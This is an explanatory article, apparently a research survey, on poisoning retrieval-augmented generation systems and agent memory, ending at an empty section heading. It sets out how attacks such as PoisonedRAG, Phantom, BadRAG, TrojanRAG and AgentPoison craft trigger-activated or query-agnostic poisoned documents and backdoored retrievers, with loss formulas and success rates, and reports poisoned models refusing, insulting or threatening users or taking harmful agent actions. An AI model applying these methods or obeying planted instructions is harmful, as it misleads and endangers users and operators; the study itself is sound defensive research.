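# Query-agnostic poisoning of retrieval systems and trigger-based attacks on language-model pipelines

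## How does a language model use retrieved documents, and where can an attacker interfere?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a query, and a language model uses them as context for its answer. Companies use RAG to get answers from material outside the model's training data, such as internal files, recent news or medical literature. The answer then depends on text that other people wrote, so anyone who can add a document to the searchable collection, called the corpus, can influence what users read. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning. Some poisoning attacks take effect only when a query contains a particular trigger. Others, called query-agnostic, work even if the attacker doesn't know what users will ask. Both grew out of a simpler attack, in which the attacker aims a false document at one known question.

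*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method using Wikipedia articles split into 21 million passages of 100 words. Replacing this corpus with a newer one updated the system's knowledge without retraining the model. An attacker who alters the corpus can likewise change the system's answers without modifying the model.

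### From a question to an answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks anything. The system cuts each document into chunks, which in the commercial service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or a piece of one) and overlap by half. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that fixes a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and measures how closely its vector lines up with each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

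$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some retrievers use the dot product $u \cdot v$ instead, which equals the cosine similarity if every vector has length one.

The retriever ranks the corpus by this score and keeps the best k entries, the top-k. For a query $q$, a corpus $D$, an embedding function $E$ and a similarity measure $\sigma$,

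$$R_k(q, D) = \operatorname{Top}_k \{\, d \in D \;\text{ranked by}\; \sigma(E(q), E(d)) \,\}$$

OpenAI gives a small worked example for the question "When did we go to the moon?" and includes a count of shared words for comparison.

| Document | Cosine similarity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969. | 0.65 | 0% |
| The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong. | 0.43 | 27% |
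| When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious. | 0.28 | 40% |

With k = 2, the model receives the first two sentences but not the one about the moon cake, even though that sentence shares the most words with the question.

The scores mean little on their own. In Google's *Generating Embeddings with EmbeddingGemma 2 and Sentence Transformers*, a sentence about the weather in Tokyo and one about buying groceries score 0.69, higher than the moon landing sentence does above with a different embedding model. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, a planted document only has to outscore the k-th best document already there. In the moon example, that document scores 0.43, so a planted sentence scoring 0.50 would take second place and push the Neil Armstrong sentence out of the results.

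Production systems add steps around this core, and a poisoned document has to get past each of them. OpenAI's service can rewrite the query before searching and can combine the cosine score with a keyword score. It returns up to ten results by default. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how many systems also pass the first batch of results through a reranker, a model that compares the query and text more closely.

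Finally, the system joins the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's question, in that order, into one prompt. The language model, here called the generator, writes its answer from that prompt. In newer products, the model also decides whether to search. OpenAI's *File search* describes a tool that the model calls when needed, and the answer includes citations to the files.

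### Two conditions for a poisoned document

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) define two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. Their attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The retrieval condition requires the document to be among the top-k results for that question. The generation condition requires it to lead the generator to give the false answer, which they test with the document as the only context.

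The two conditions can conflict. A text identical to the question would rank very high but give the generator no information, while a persuasive false passage might be too dissimilar to the question to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each document from a retrieval part and a generation part, one for each condition. The generation part is a short passage asserting the false answer. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself as the retrieval part, since no other text is more similar to it.

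They tested the parts separately and together on 100 questions from each of three standard question-answering datasets. For each question, they planted five texts in a corpus of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five. In the table, the first figure is the share of questions that got the attacker's answer, and the figure in brackets is the average share of the five retrieved texts that were poisoned.

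| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False passage alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both parts | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

The top row clearly shows that retrieval alone does nothing for this attacker. More surprisingly, in the HotpotQA column, the retriever found the false passage almost every time without help, presumably because a statement about a narrow subject is already similar to questions about it. Honest documents are found the same way, which is part of why poisoned ones can be hard to tell apart from them.

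These numbers come from a set-up that is generous to the attacker, though. Five planted texts competed for five retrieval slots, so in the successful runs the generator received little except poisoned text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

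### Measuring the two conditions

Each condition has its own rate. The retrieval success rate is the share of target queries for which at least one poisoned document enters the top-k. The attack success rate is the share of answers that do what the attacker wanted, and it needs more care, because researchers count it over different sets of queries. Zou and colleagues count over all target questions. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, a study of poisoning without known queries, count only the cases where the poisoned document surfaced, and leave the rate undefined for attacks that never got that far. The two versions are linked by a product:

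$$\text{success over all queries} = \text{retrieval success} \times \text{success once retrieved}$$

On a set of biomedical questions, Chen and colleagues planted one document in each of 1,000 trials. The document entered the top five results in 75.7% of trials, and when it did, a judging model found the false claim in 78.3% of the answers. The attack therefore succeeded in 59% of all trials, ignoring occasional cases where the model gives the attacker's answer without retrieving the document. The 78.3% figure alone overstates the attack's success because it leaves out the trials where the document wasn't retrieved.

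A longer retrieved list is more likely to include the poisoned document, but that document is then less likely to sway the answer, so the product of the two probabilities can stay nearly the same. When Chen and colleagues let the system retrieve twenty documents, the poisoned one was among them in 95.1% of trials, but it competed with more unpoisoned documents and swayed only 62.8% of those answers. The attack therefore succeeded in about 60% of all trials, practically the same as with the shorter list.

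### False content and hidden instructions

PoisonedRAG changes the answer by supplying a false fact, but a planted document can also instruct the model to respond in a certain way regardless of the evidence. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where the system will retrieve it. The attack works because instructions and evidence reach the model in the same stream of text, and the model may treat a sentence in a retrieved page as a command. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page steered the Bing Chat sidebar when it read the page.

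An injected instruction can direct the system to do anything the application is able to do, whereas a false fact only changes what the system tells people about one subject. Greshake and colleagues list theft of user data, calls to other software, and emails that spread the injection to other users. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Data and model poisoning and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings have separate entries lower on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

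False content seems to work better than injected instructions when the attacker only wants to plant a wrong answer. Zou and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded for 62% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG's false content. But the instructions were also retrieved less often, so the gap reflects both retrieval and the effect on the model's answer. Chen and colleagues provide a fairer comparison using questions about recent events, for which both kinds of document were retrieved in at least 98% of trials. When retrieved, the instructions produced the attacker's answer 27% of the time and the false content 54%. On financial reports, the figures were 80% and 89%, so the advantage depends heavily on the material.

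A defender can look for instructions to a language model because they seem out of place in text such as an encyclopedia article. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detects such instructions reliably with few false alarms. A false sentence about a company's chief executive is harder to detect because it has the same form as a true one.

### Points of access

The corpus is the most exposed part of the system, since many operators fill it automatically from sources that anyone can write to. An attacker can publish a web page and promote it in search engines, post on social media or a forum, add a file to a public code repository, or edit a wiki. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious edits. Attackers can also reach private collections. An insider can place a file in a company's shared folder, a customer can upload one, and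 an outsider can email an inbox that an assistant reads, without the recipient having to do anything.

Agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, often have a memory that can also be attacked. They save records of past tasks there and retrieve similar ones later, so a poisoned record behaves much like a poisoned document. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) contrasts two attacks on this memory. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the memory directly, while MINJA needs only a user's ordinary access. In MINJA, the attacker sends queries that lead the agent to save the harmful record itself, and that record can then mislead other users, as *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) explains. MINJA's developers reported getting their records stored more than 95% of the time and succeeding in over 70% of attacks on most datasets.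 *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that they measured these rates largely in idealised conditions.

An attacker can also tamper with the models. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanRAG, which trains the retriever to fetch the attacker's documents for certain queries, and BALD, which fine-tunes the generator to misbehave when a retrieved text contains a particular feature. Both leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. These attacks require much more than posting a web page. They are hard to carry out when the operator gets its models directly from a large company, and easier when it downloads a model that a stranger has modified.

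The last place an attacker can interfere is the prompt. Some attacks surveyed by Tran and colleagues hide a trigger in the instructions that accompany a user's question and plant documents that match it. Users can also add an attacker's text to the prompt themselves if they paste text from a website without noticing everything it contains.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attacks by how much of the system the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has a model's internal parameters and can calculate how each change to a document would move its score. With black-box access, the attacker must work without the parameters or this calculation. The labels apply to each component separately, so an attack can be white-box for the retriever and black-box for the generator. White-box access to a retriever is sometimes a realistic assumption. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example,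 uses a publicly downloadable retriever by default.

Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. Tran and colleagues use it for an attacker who can send queries and see the results, while the black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG cannot even query the retriever. Seeing inside the retriever helps little if the attacker can copy the question into the document. PoisonedRAG's black-box and white-box attacks both succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, and on HotpotQA the black-box attack did better, at 99% against 94%.

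The attack therefore depends on the attacker knowing the question, which the term "black-box" doesn't make clear. Chen and colleagues compared the requirements of twelve earlier attack variants. Four needed no access to the retriever's parameters or outputs, but all four needed the users' questions in advance. Three of these needed the exact wording, and the other needed a set of questions on the topic.

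## What distinguishes a trigger-based attack from a query-agnostic one?

An attacker who has to know a question in advance can mislead only the people who ask it. Other attacks reach everyone who asks about a subject, everyone who uses a certain phrase, or a large share of all users. The queries that bring a poisoned document into the top-k make up its activation set. For a document $d$ planted in a corpus $D$,

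$$A(d) = \{\, q : d \in R_k(q, D \cup \{d\}) \,\}$$

The document's exposure is the share of all queries that belong to this set. If $T$ is the system's traffic, meaning the mix of queries that users actually send, then

$$\text{exposure}(d) = \Pr_{q \sim T}\,[\, q \in A(d) \,]$$

When an attacker plants several documents, a query that retrieves any one of them counts.

The activation set and exposure both depend partly on factors outside the attacker's control. An operator who raises k enlarges the activation set, and new benign documents on the same subject can shrink it. Exposure also changes when users start asking about something else, even if the corpus and the retriever stay the same.

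### Exposure and retrieval success

Exposure is different from the retrieval success rate, which covers only the queries the attacker is targeting. Experiments in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) show how large the difference can be. The attack, GASLITE, adds optimised text to a message the attacker wants people to see, so that a retriever ranks the message highly. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages and about half a million real search queries, and chose eight subjects to attack. Of those queries, 123 were about Harry Potter and 494 were about vaccines, the most common of the eight subjects.

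A document retrieved for every Potter query and no others would have a retrieval success rate of 100% but an exposure of about 0.025%. A set of documents retrieved for every query about all eight subjects would reach only 0.5% of the queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried to reach MS MARCO's queries in general. With 100 planted passages, they got into the top ten for between 5% and 20% of unseen queries on most retrievers. Their attack on single subjects had a higher success rate, with ten passages reaching more than half of the unseen queries about a subject on average, on six of the nine retrievers. But half of the Potter queries is only about 0.012% of all the queries in the collection, so the general attack reaches at least 400 times as many.

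This comparison uses MS MARCO queries to stand in for user traffic, but no real system gets exactly that mix of questions. On a fan site's chatbot, nearly every question might be about Harry Potter, so the narrow attack could reach most users.

### From one question to all of them

PoisonedRAG is at the narrow end of the scale, since its activation set contains only the target question and any paraphrases that happen to retrieve the same text. An attack on a topic is wider, because the attacker knows what people will ask about but not how they will word it, and works from a sample of questions. Attacks on many unrelated queries are at the wide end. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found that with one particularly weak retriever, a single planted passage entered the top 20 for 84% of test questions.

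Trigger-based attacks don't have a fixed place on this scale, because their exposure depends on how often people use the trigger. In *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), the trigger can be a name such as "LeBron James", so the exposure is roughly the share of users who mention him. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses both odd strings such as "cf", which hardly anyone types by accident, and ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which could appear in front of almost any question. With a common enough phrase, a trigger-based attack could have more exposure than an attack on a popular topic.

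A trigger and a topic can also overlap. Ben-Tov and Sharif found their subjects by extracting nouns from the queries, so an attack on the subject "Potter" and a Phantom attack with the trigger "Potter" would target much the same people. In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) let a group of related words act as the trigger, which makes the trigger resemble a topic. For the subject "Republican", these words include "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life", according to *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025).

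Trigger-based and query-agnostic attacks differ in how they treat queries the attacker isn't targeting. Phantom and BadRAG build a document to be similar to queries with the trigger and dissimilar to queries without it. GASLITE only makes its passage similar to the average of the target queries, without making it dissimilar to others. A GASLITE passage about Potter might therefore be retrieved for a question about another wizard, which would be acceptable to its attacker. In a trigger-based attack, this would be a failure, because the document is supposed to be retrieved only when the trigger is present.

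### Two meanings of "query-agnostic"

An attack can be both trigger-based and query-agnostic. Chaudhari and colleagues describe Phantom as "query agnostic trigger-activated poisoning" and also call it universal. They mean that once the trigger is present, the rest of the query can be anything.

Elsewhere, "query-agnostic" has two other meanings. It can mean that the attacker builds the attack without knowing the queries, or that the attack works across many different queries. Neither property implies the other, and two recent attacks each have only one.

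Chen and colleagues give the attacker in MIRAGE no user queries and keep the real ones for testing. The attacker starts from a genuine document, uses a language model to generate questions people might have about it, and optimises the poisoned version against those questions. But the attack targets only one fact, such as the result of an election, or the set of facts in one source document. The attacker therefore knows a good deal about the queries, since the attack affects only people who ask about that fact or document.

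*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the second property. It plants around 100 texts to affect as many as 2,000 queries on unrelated subjects. The attacker optimises these texts against a chosen set of queries. An attacker who doesn't know which queries users will send uses a substitute set and relies on the effect carrying over. Tran and colleagues caution that the attack's success then depends on how well the substitute set represents the queries people send.

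The table compares these attacks with some of the others on both properties and on what each attacker needs. The gradients column shows which attacks need white-box access to the retriever or a close copy.

| Attack | Built without users' queries? | Reaches unrelated queries? | Needs gradients? | Needs control of the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | No, uses the exact question | No, one question | No | No |
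| GASLITE on a topic | Partly, uses a sample on the topic | No, one topic | Yes | No |
| Phantom | Partly, uses any sample and adds the trigger | Only if they contain the trigger | Yes | No |
| AgentPoison | Partly, uses a sample of ordinary queries | Only if they contain the trigger | Yes | Yes |
| UniC-RAG | No, uses the target queries or a substitute sample | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRAGE | Yes, invents its own | No, one fact or source document | No | No |

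Every attacker in the table also needs write access to the corpus or memory. This usually means the attacker can add documents but not change or delete existing ones (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). TrojanRAG, which isn't in the table, also needs the victim to install the attacker's retriever.

None of these attacks has a "yes" in both of the first two columns. Zhong and colleagues come closest, with passages built from general-knowledge questions that were also retrieved for questions about finance. But as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out, they assume access to a full training set of queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe their version of this attacker as one who "Knows (Almost) Nothing", where "almost" refers to 25,000 sample queries. An attacker can easily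 get such samples from MS MARCO and similar public collections, but it is harder to know whether a particular company's users ask similar questions.

The first column is also a weaker guide to how much an attacker knows than it seems. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that a GASLITE attacker can replace the sample of real queries on a topic with synthetic ones. That attacker would know no more about the real queries than MIRAGE's does. The remaining difference is that GASLITE needs gradients from the retriever, while MIRAGE uses other models in place of the victim's.

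Some classifications merge the two properties. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they aim at a fixed target known in advance or at a combined effect over unknown future queries. MIRAGE and UniC-RAG both fall into the second group, even though MIRAGE concerns a single fact or document and UniC-RAG concerns thousands of unrelated questions. An operator should see a MIRAGE document mostly in answers about its own subject, like any honest document, whereas a UniC-RAG text would turn up under questions with little in common.

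### Two meanings of "trigger"

Papers also use "trigger" in two senses. In Phantom, BadRAG and TrojanRAG, it is a feature of the user's query. In GASLITE, it is the optimised text that the attacker attaches to the message inside the planted passage, which serves the same purpose as the retrieval part of a PoisonedRAG document. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) also uses the second sense, for generated text that blends into a document's subject matter.

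The second usage may come from earlier work on text classifiers. Zhong and colleagues relate their attack to the "universal adversarial triggers" of 2019, phrases that cause a classifier to make mistakes when added to the start of any input. They point out that poisoning a corpus is more realistic because the attacker doesn't have to alter each query. Some papers still call the optimised phrase a "trigger", even though it is now in the document instead of the input.

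Claims about detection depend on whether the attacker's text is in a planted document or in the query. A defender can search the corpus for text in a planted document from the day the attacker adds it. A trigger in the query might never appear in the corpus, and the defender might have no example of it until somebody uses it. In AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the trigger is in both places. The attacker plants records that each contain an ordinary query with the trigger added, and a user's query has to contain the same trigger to retrieve them.

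Trigger-based attacks also differ in how the attacker chooses the trigger. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that AgentPoison searches for a string that works well with the retriever, while BadRAG fixes the trigger beforehand and optimises the document to suit it. Searching for a trigger can make retrieval more reliable, but users have no particular reason to type the resulting string. An attacker who fixes the trigger first can pick a name that is already popular and rely on users to type it.

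The main objection to trigger-based attacks, made by Chen and colleagues in the MIRAGE paper, is that they depend on tampering with the user's query, which is rarely possible in practice. Geng and colleagues similarly set these attacks aside because an attacker normally doesn't control what users ask. The objection is strong against AgentPoison, where somebody has to insert an unusual string. It doesn't apply to Phantom, whose attacker picks a brand or a person's name because users will mention it themselves. It also doesn't apply to BadRAG's groups of everyday words or TrojanRAG's ordinary phrases, although the MIRAGE paper lists both attacks as needing control of the query.

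### Which came first?

Zhong and colleagues published their attack on unrelated queries in October 2023, before the trigger-based attacks Phantom and TrojanRAG (May 2024), BadRAG (June) and AgentPoison (July). Work on broad attacks continued alongside these. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, which improves on the method of Zhong and colleagues, came out in June 2024.

When Geng and colleagues described attacks on a broad range of queries as unexplored in 2025, they meant attacks that also aim to control what the generator writes. Zhong and colleagues had mainly studied whether a passage would be retrieved and, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, set no goal for the generator's output. Geng and colleagues' UniC-RAG added one, such as making the system refuse to answer or include a malicious link.

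Since 2024, researchers have changed what they assume about the attacker. Chaudhari and colleagues presented Phantom as an advance on PoisonedRAG because it didn't need a predefined query. Geng and colleagues then removed the need for a trigger, and Chen and colleagues also removed the need for gradients and real queries. Of the earlier attacks that the MIRAGE paper compares, only LIAR needs no knowledge of the queries, but it requires gradients and access to other documents in the corpus.

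Many attacks still assume fixed, known targets, though. *ToxicRAG* (September 2026) builds one document for each known question. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected up to April 2026, 33 deal with fixed, known targets. The other 31 include attacks that extract private data as well as those that poison answers. Of the 56 defences, 54 are designed for fixed targets. The other two, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, are mainly meant to keep private information from leaking out of the corpus, not to prevent poisoning across many unknown queries.

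## How do trigger-based attacks work?

An attacker who can only add documents has to make the retrieval of those documents depend on the trigger, either by wording them to suit the trigger or by choosing a trigger that suits the retriever. If the attacker can tamper with the retriever or the generator, they can instead train that model to respond to the trigger, and the documents may then look completely ordinary.

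### Fitting a document to a trigger

The attacker in BadRAG starts with a set of ordinary queries and makes a copy of each one with the trigger added. Xue and colleagues then borrow contrastive learning, the method developers use to train many retrievers. In normal training, the retriever changes until each question lies close to the passage that answers it and far from other passages. In BadRAG, the retriever stays fixed and the document changes. If $\tau$ is the trigger, $q \oplus \tau$ a query with the trigger added, and $E$ the embedding, the attacker looks for the document $d$ with the smallest loss:

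$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{e^{E(q \oplus \tau)\cdot E(d)}}{e^{E(q \oplus \tau)\cdot E(d)} + \sum_{q'} e^{E(q')\cdot E(d)}}\right]$$

The sum runs over the queries without the trigger. Suppose there is only one such query, and the document scores 2 both with and without the trigger. The fraction is then one half and the loss is 0.69. If the score without the trigger falls to 0, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Raising the score with the trigger to 4 instead has the same effect, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores.

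Phantom uses a simpler loss, the average score without the trigger minus the average score with it. When the retriever scores by dot product, this can be rearranged to show what the attacker is looking for:

$$L(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[E(q_j)\cdot E(d) - E(q_j \oplus \tau)\cdot E(d)\big] = -\,\delta \cdot E(d)$$

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[E(q_j \oplus \tau) - E(q_j)\big]$$

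Here $\delta$ is the average shift that the trigger word causes in a query's embedding, and the document's embedding should point in the same direction. No document will work well if the word hardly shifts query embeddings or shifts each one differently.

The attacker therefore can't use just any word as a trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words from MS MARCO queries and called a word viable if the attack succeeded more than once. About half were viable. They could often predict which words would work by comparing the average embedding of 50 queries containing the word with that of 50 queries without it. The further apart the two averages were, the more likely the word was to work. The calculation doesn't require a corpus or a poisoned document, so a defender could also use it to list the words most likely to work as triggers.

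The attacker still has to find a text whose embedding points in the right direction. Both attacks start with a string of placeholders and replace them one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement will lower the loss most. Repeating the trigger doesn't work. When Chaudhari and colleagues filled a passage with "xbox", "netflix" or "lebron james", the passage never ranked in the top five, presumably because the retriever responds to the meaning of the whole text.

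A topic is harder to target than a single word because each of the topic's words shifts query embeddings in a different direction. Xue and colleagues first optimised ten passages for a set of related words at once, but these were retrieved for only 29.6% of the queries containing those words. They then made a separate passage for each word, grouped the passages with similar embeddings, and merged each group into one passage. Ten merged passages were retrieved for 98.2% of the queries.

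### What one planted document can do

A Phantom document contains a string for the retriever and a command for the generator. If the generator does not follow the command, the attacker adds a second optimised string to overcome its safety training. Chaudhari and colleagues planted one such document among the 8 million passages of MS MARCO. They tested each trigger on 25 real queries that already contained it and ran each experiment three times.

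The table covers two of the attack's goals, making the system refuse to answer and making it express hatred of the person or brand in the query. Each cell gives the success rate without and then with the attack, measured over all test queries, including those for which the system didn't retrieve the document. The last column instead gives the share of queries for which it did.

| Goal | Trigger | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama 3 8B | Document in top five |
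|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | iphone | 13% → 88% | 49% → 80% | 7% → 75% | 91% |
| Refusal | netflix | 33% → 97% | 57% → 85% | 12% → 93% | 97% |
| Refusal | spotify | 16% → 100% | 57% → 67% | 19% → 81% | 100% |
| Hostile opinion | amazon | 0% → 89% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 88% | 91% |
| Hostile opinion | lebron james | 0% → 81% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 96% | 96% |
| Hostile opinion | xbox | 0% → 88% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 85% | 89% |

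The refusal rates need to be compared with those before the attack. Gemma-7B already refused 57% of the Spotify queries, so the attack added only about 9 percentage points. The hostile opinions are clearer evidence, since no model produced them without the attack. But many of Llama 3's answers opened with the hostile sentence and then answered the question correctly, so some attacks counted as successes even though the user still got the right information.

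Attacks with more harmful goals succeeded less often. With the trigger "Marilyn Monroe", Llama 3 used an email tool without being asked to in 64% of tests. With "BMW", Vicuna insulted the user in 52% of tests and Llama 3 threatened the user in 28%.

All these attackers had access to the parameters of both the retriever and the generator. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the refusal attack on two OpenAI models whose parameters they couldn't access. It succeeded for 51% to 68% of queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the trigger, and 11% to 25% on GPT-4. They don't report how often these models refused without the attack, so some of the refusals might have happened anyway.

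The choice of retriever matters even more. Most of the high figures for Phantom and BadRAG come from Contriever, an open-source retriever that is easy to attack. A Phantom document built for Contriever entered the top five for only 16% of queries on a fine-tuned version of the same retriever, and for none on DPR or ANCE. Building the document for DPR directly helped, but it still missed between 29% and 62% of queries. Xue and colleagues also found Contriever the easiest to attack when they built BadRAG passages for each retriever separately. For Natural Questions queries with the trigger, a poisoned passage entered the top ten 99.9% of the time on Contriever, 74.9% on ANCE and 16.9% on DPR. Without the trigger, the rate was below 0.5% on all three.

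BadRAG may also have attacked an easier corpus. Xue and colleagues describe their ten poisoned passages as 0.04% of the corpus, which would make it about 25,000 passages, compared with at least 2.7 million in the PoisonedRAG experiments. A smaller corpus contains fewer clean passages that could outrank a poisoned one.

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked a commercial product, NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions from files on the user's computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they built their documents for Contriever. In the product's default collection of gaming articles, their document ranked first for questions about the Xbox, and the answers began with a hostile sentence. In a collection of about 50,000 Enron emails, questions containing "credit" made the model print the emails it had retrieved. These individual examples show that the attack can work on a real product,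 but the team gave no success rate. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

BadRAG's attacker knows nothing about the generator and relies instead on the model's safety training. To cause a denial of service, the attacker plants a passage suggesting that the retrieved text is private, which makes a safety-trained model reluctant to reveal it. GPT-4 refused 74.6% of Natural Questions queries containing the trigger, and Claude 3 Opus, the more cautious model, refused 99.5%. A plain instruction to ignore the context produced refusals only 2.4% of the time.

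To influence opinions, Xue and colleagues planted real news articles that were accurate but one-sided. Negative answers rose from 0.2% to 72% of GPT-4's answers about Donald Trump. Fact-checking would not catch such an article, but the meaningless string added for the retriever might still reveal the attack.

### Fitting the trigger to the retriever

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) optimises the trigger instead of the document. It targets agents whose memory stores each past query with its solution. When a new query arrives, the agent receives the solutions to similar past queries as examples. If the new query and a stored one contain the same unusual phrase, the phrase itself can make them similar.

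The attacker looks for a phrase that moves every query into an empty region of the embedding space. If $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centres of the clusters formed by the ordinary records, $Q$ is a sample of queries and $\bar{E}_\tau$ is the average embedding of those queries with the trigger, the phrase should minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus \tau) - c_n \rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus \tau) - \bar{E}_\tau \rVert$$

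The first term favors triggers that place queries far from the ordinary records, and the second favors triggers that keep those queries close to one another. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The trigger must also read naturally in the query and make the harmful action likely. It can go anywhere in the query, so an attacker could append it to any question and retrieve the same poisoned records each time.

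Because the attacker controls both the trigger and the record it retrieves, very little poison can be enough. One poisoned record produced an average retrieval rate of 62%, and a single-token trigger reached 79%. The trigger doesn't have to be exact either, because any wording that puts the query in roughly the right region of the embedding space will work. On a driving agent, retrieval fell from 80% to 66% when the researchers reworded the trigger and to 47% when they inserted three random letters.

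Chen and colleagues' abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but that matches their retrieval rate of 81.2%, which counts only tests in which every retrieved record was poisoned. In those tests, the agent chose the harmful action 59.4% of the time. They report that 62.6% of all tests ended in harm, such as a collision or a deleted patient record.

Even that last figure seems too high. In one set-up, a health-records agent running on Llama 3 chose the harmful action in only 7.7% of the tests where it had retrieved the poison, yet final harm was recorded in 68.9% of tests. The agent got only about a third of its tasks right with no attack at all, so some of the "harm" was presumably its ordinary failures. The attack is more convincing on the same agent running on GPT-3.5, where the rates of retrieval and harmful action both exceeded 90%.

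### Triggers trained into the retriever

An attacker who can train the retriever doesn't need to search for a suitable word or a strange string, because training can tie almost any trigger to almost any document. In TrojanRAG, the attacker publishes a ready-made retriever and document collection for others to install. Cheng and colleagues train the retriever on ordinary question-passage pairs, which keep it useful, and on pairs that link a question containing the trigger to the attacker's passage. A language model writes the poisoned passages, so they are fluent and relevant to the question.

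Attackers can keep several backdoors apart by giving each its own type of question. For example, all "who" questions with one trigger might lead to the same false name, while "where" questions with another trigger lead to a false place. One false answer per question type is easier for the retriever to learn than a different false answer for every question.

Cheng and colleagues compared rare tokens with phrases that users might ordinarily type as triggers. With Vicuna as the generator, answers to Natural Questions queries exactly matched the attacker's target 90% of the time for rare tokens and 89% for ordinary phrases, compared with 5% for a clean system. On HotpotQA, the rates were 75% for rare tokens and 61% for ordinary phrases. The attack doesn't modify the generator, so replacing it with a newer model wouldn't remove the backdoor.

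The attacker may not have to train the retriever. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the victim's training data, using grammar mistakes as the trigger. They introduced 27 types of error, drawn from essays by students learning English, into both the question and the correct passage in a fifth of the training examples. Each question kept its correct passage, so someone checking the pairs would find no mismatches. The retriever still learned to match text containing mistakes with other text containing mistakes. The attacker then added 10,000 passages containing errors to a corpus of 21 million.

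Across five question sets, at least one of these passages ranked in the top five for 9% to 52% of the questions with mistakes and for at most 1.5% of correct questions. Long and colleagues measured only retrieval and didn't test what a generator would do with the passages. Their main results also don't show how an unpoisoned retriever handles the questions with mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

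The attack's success depends heavily on how the victim trains the retriever. During training, the retriever learns to rank correct passages above wrong ones. If the wrong passages come from the same batch of examples, some contain mistakes too, so the retriever also learns to keep texts with mistakes apart. On one set of questions, a poisoned passage then surfaced for only 3.4% of the questions with mistakes. The figure rose to 59.9% when the wrong passages were all similar-looking ones from a keyword search, which were nearly always free of planted errors. But the attack was also much less discreet, because a poisoned passage surfaced for 14.5% of the questions without mistakes.

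The attacker has to corrupt 20% of the training data and plant thousands of passages, whereas Phantom needs only a single document. Paraphrasing the query may be a simple remedy. Long and colleagues found that it corrects the mistakes, but they dismissed it as impractical because developers would have to set it up in advance. Some services, including OpenAI's, now rewrite queries before searching anyway, which might stop the trigger from working even if nobody knows it is there.

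### Triggers trained into the generator

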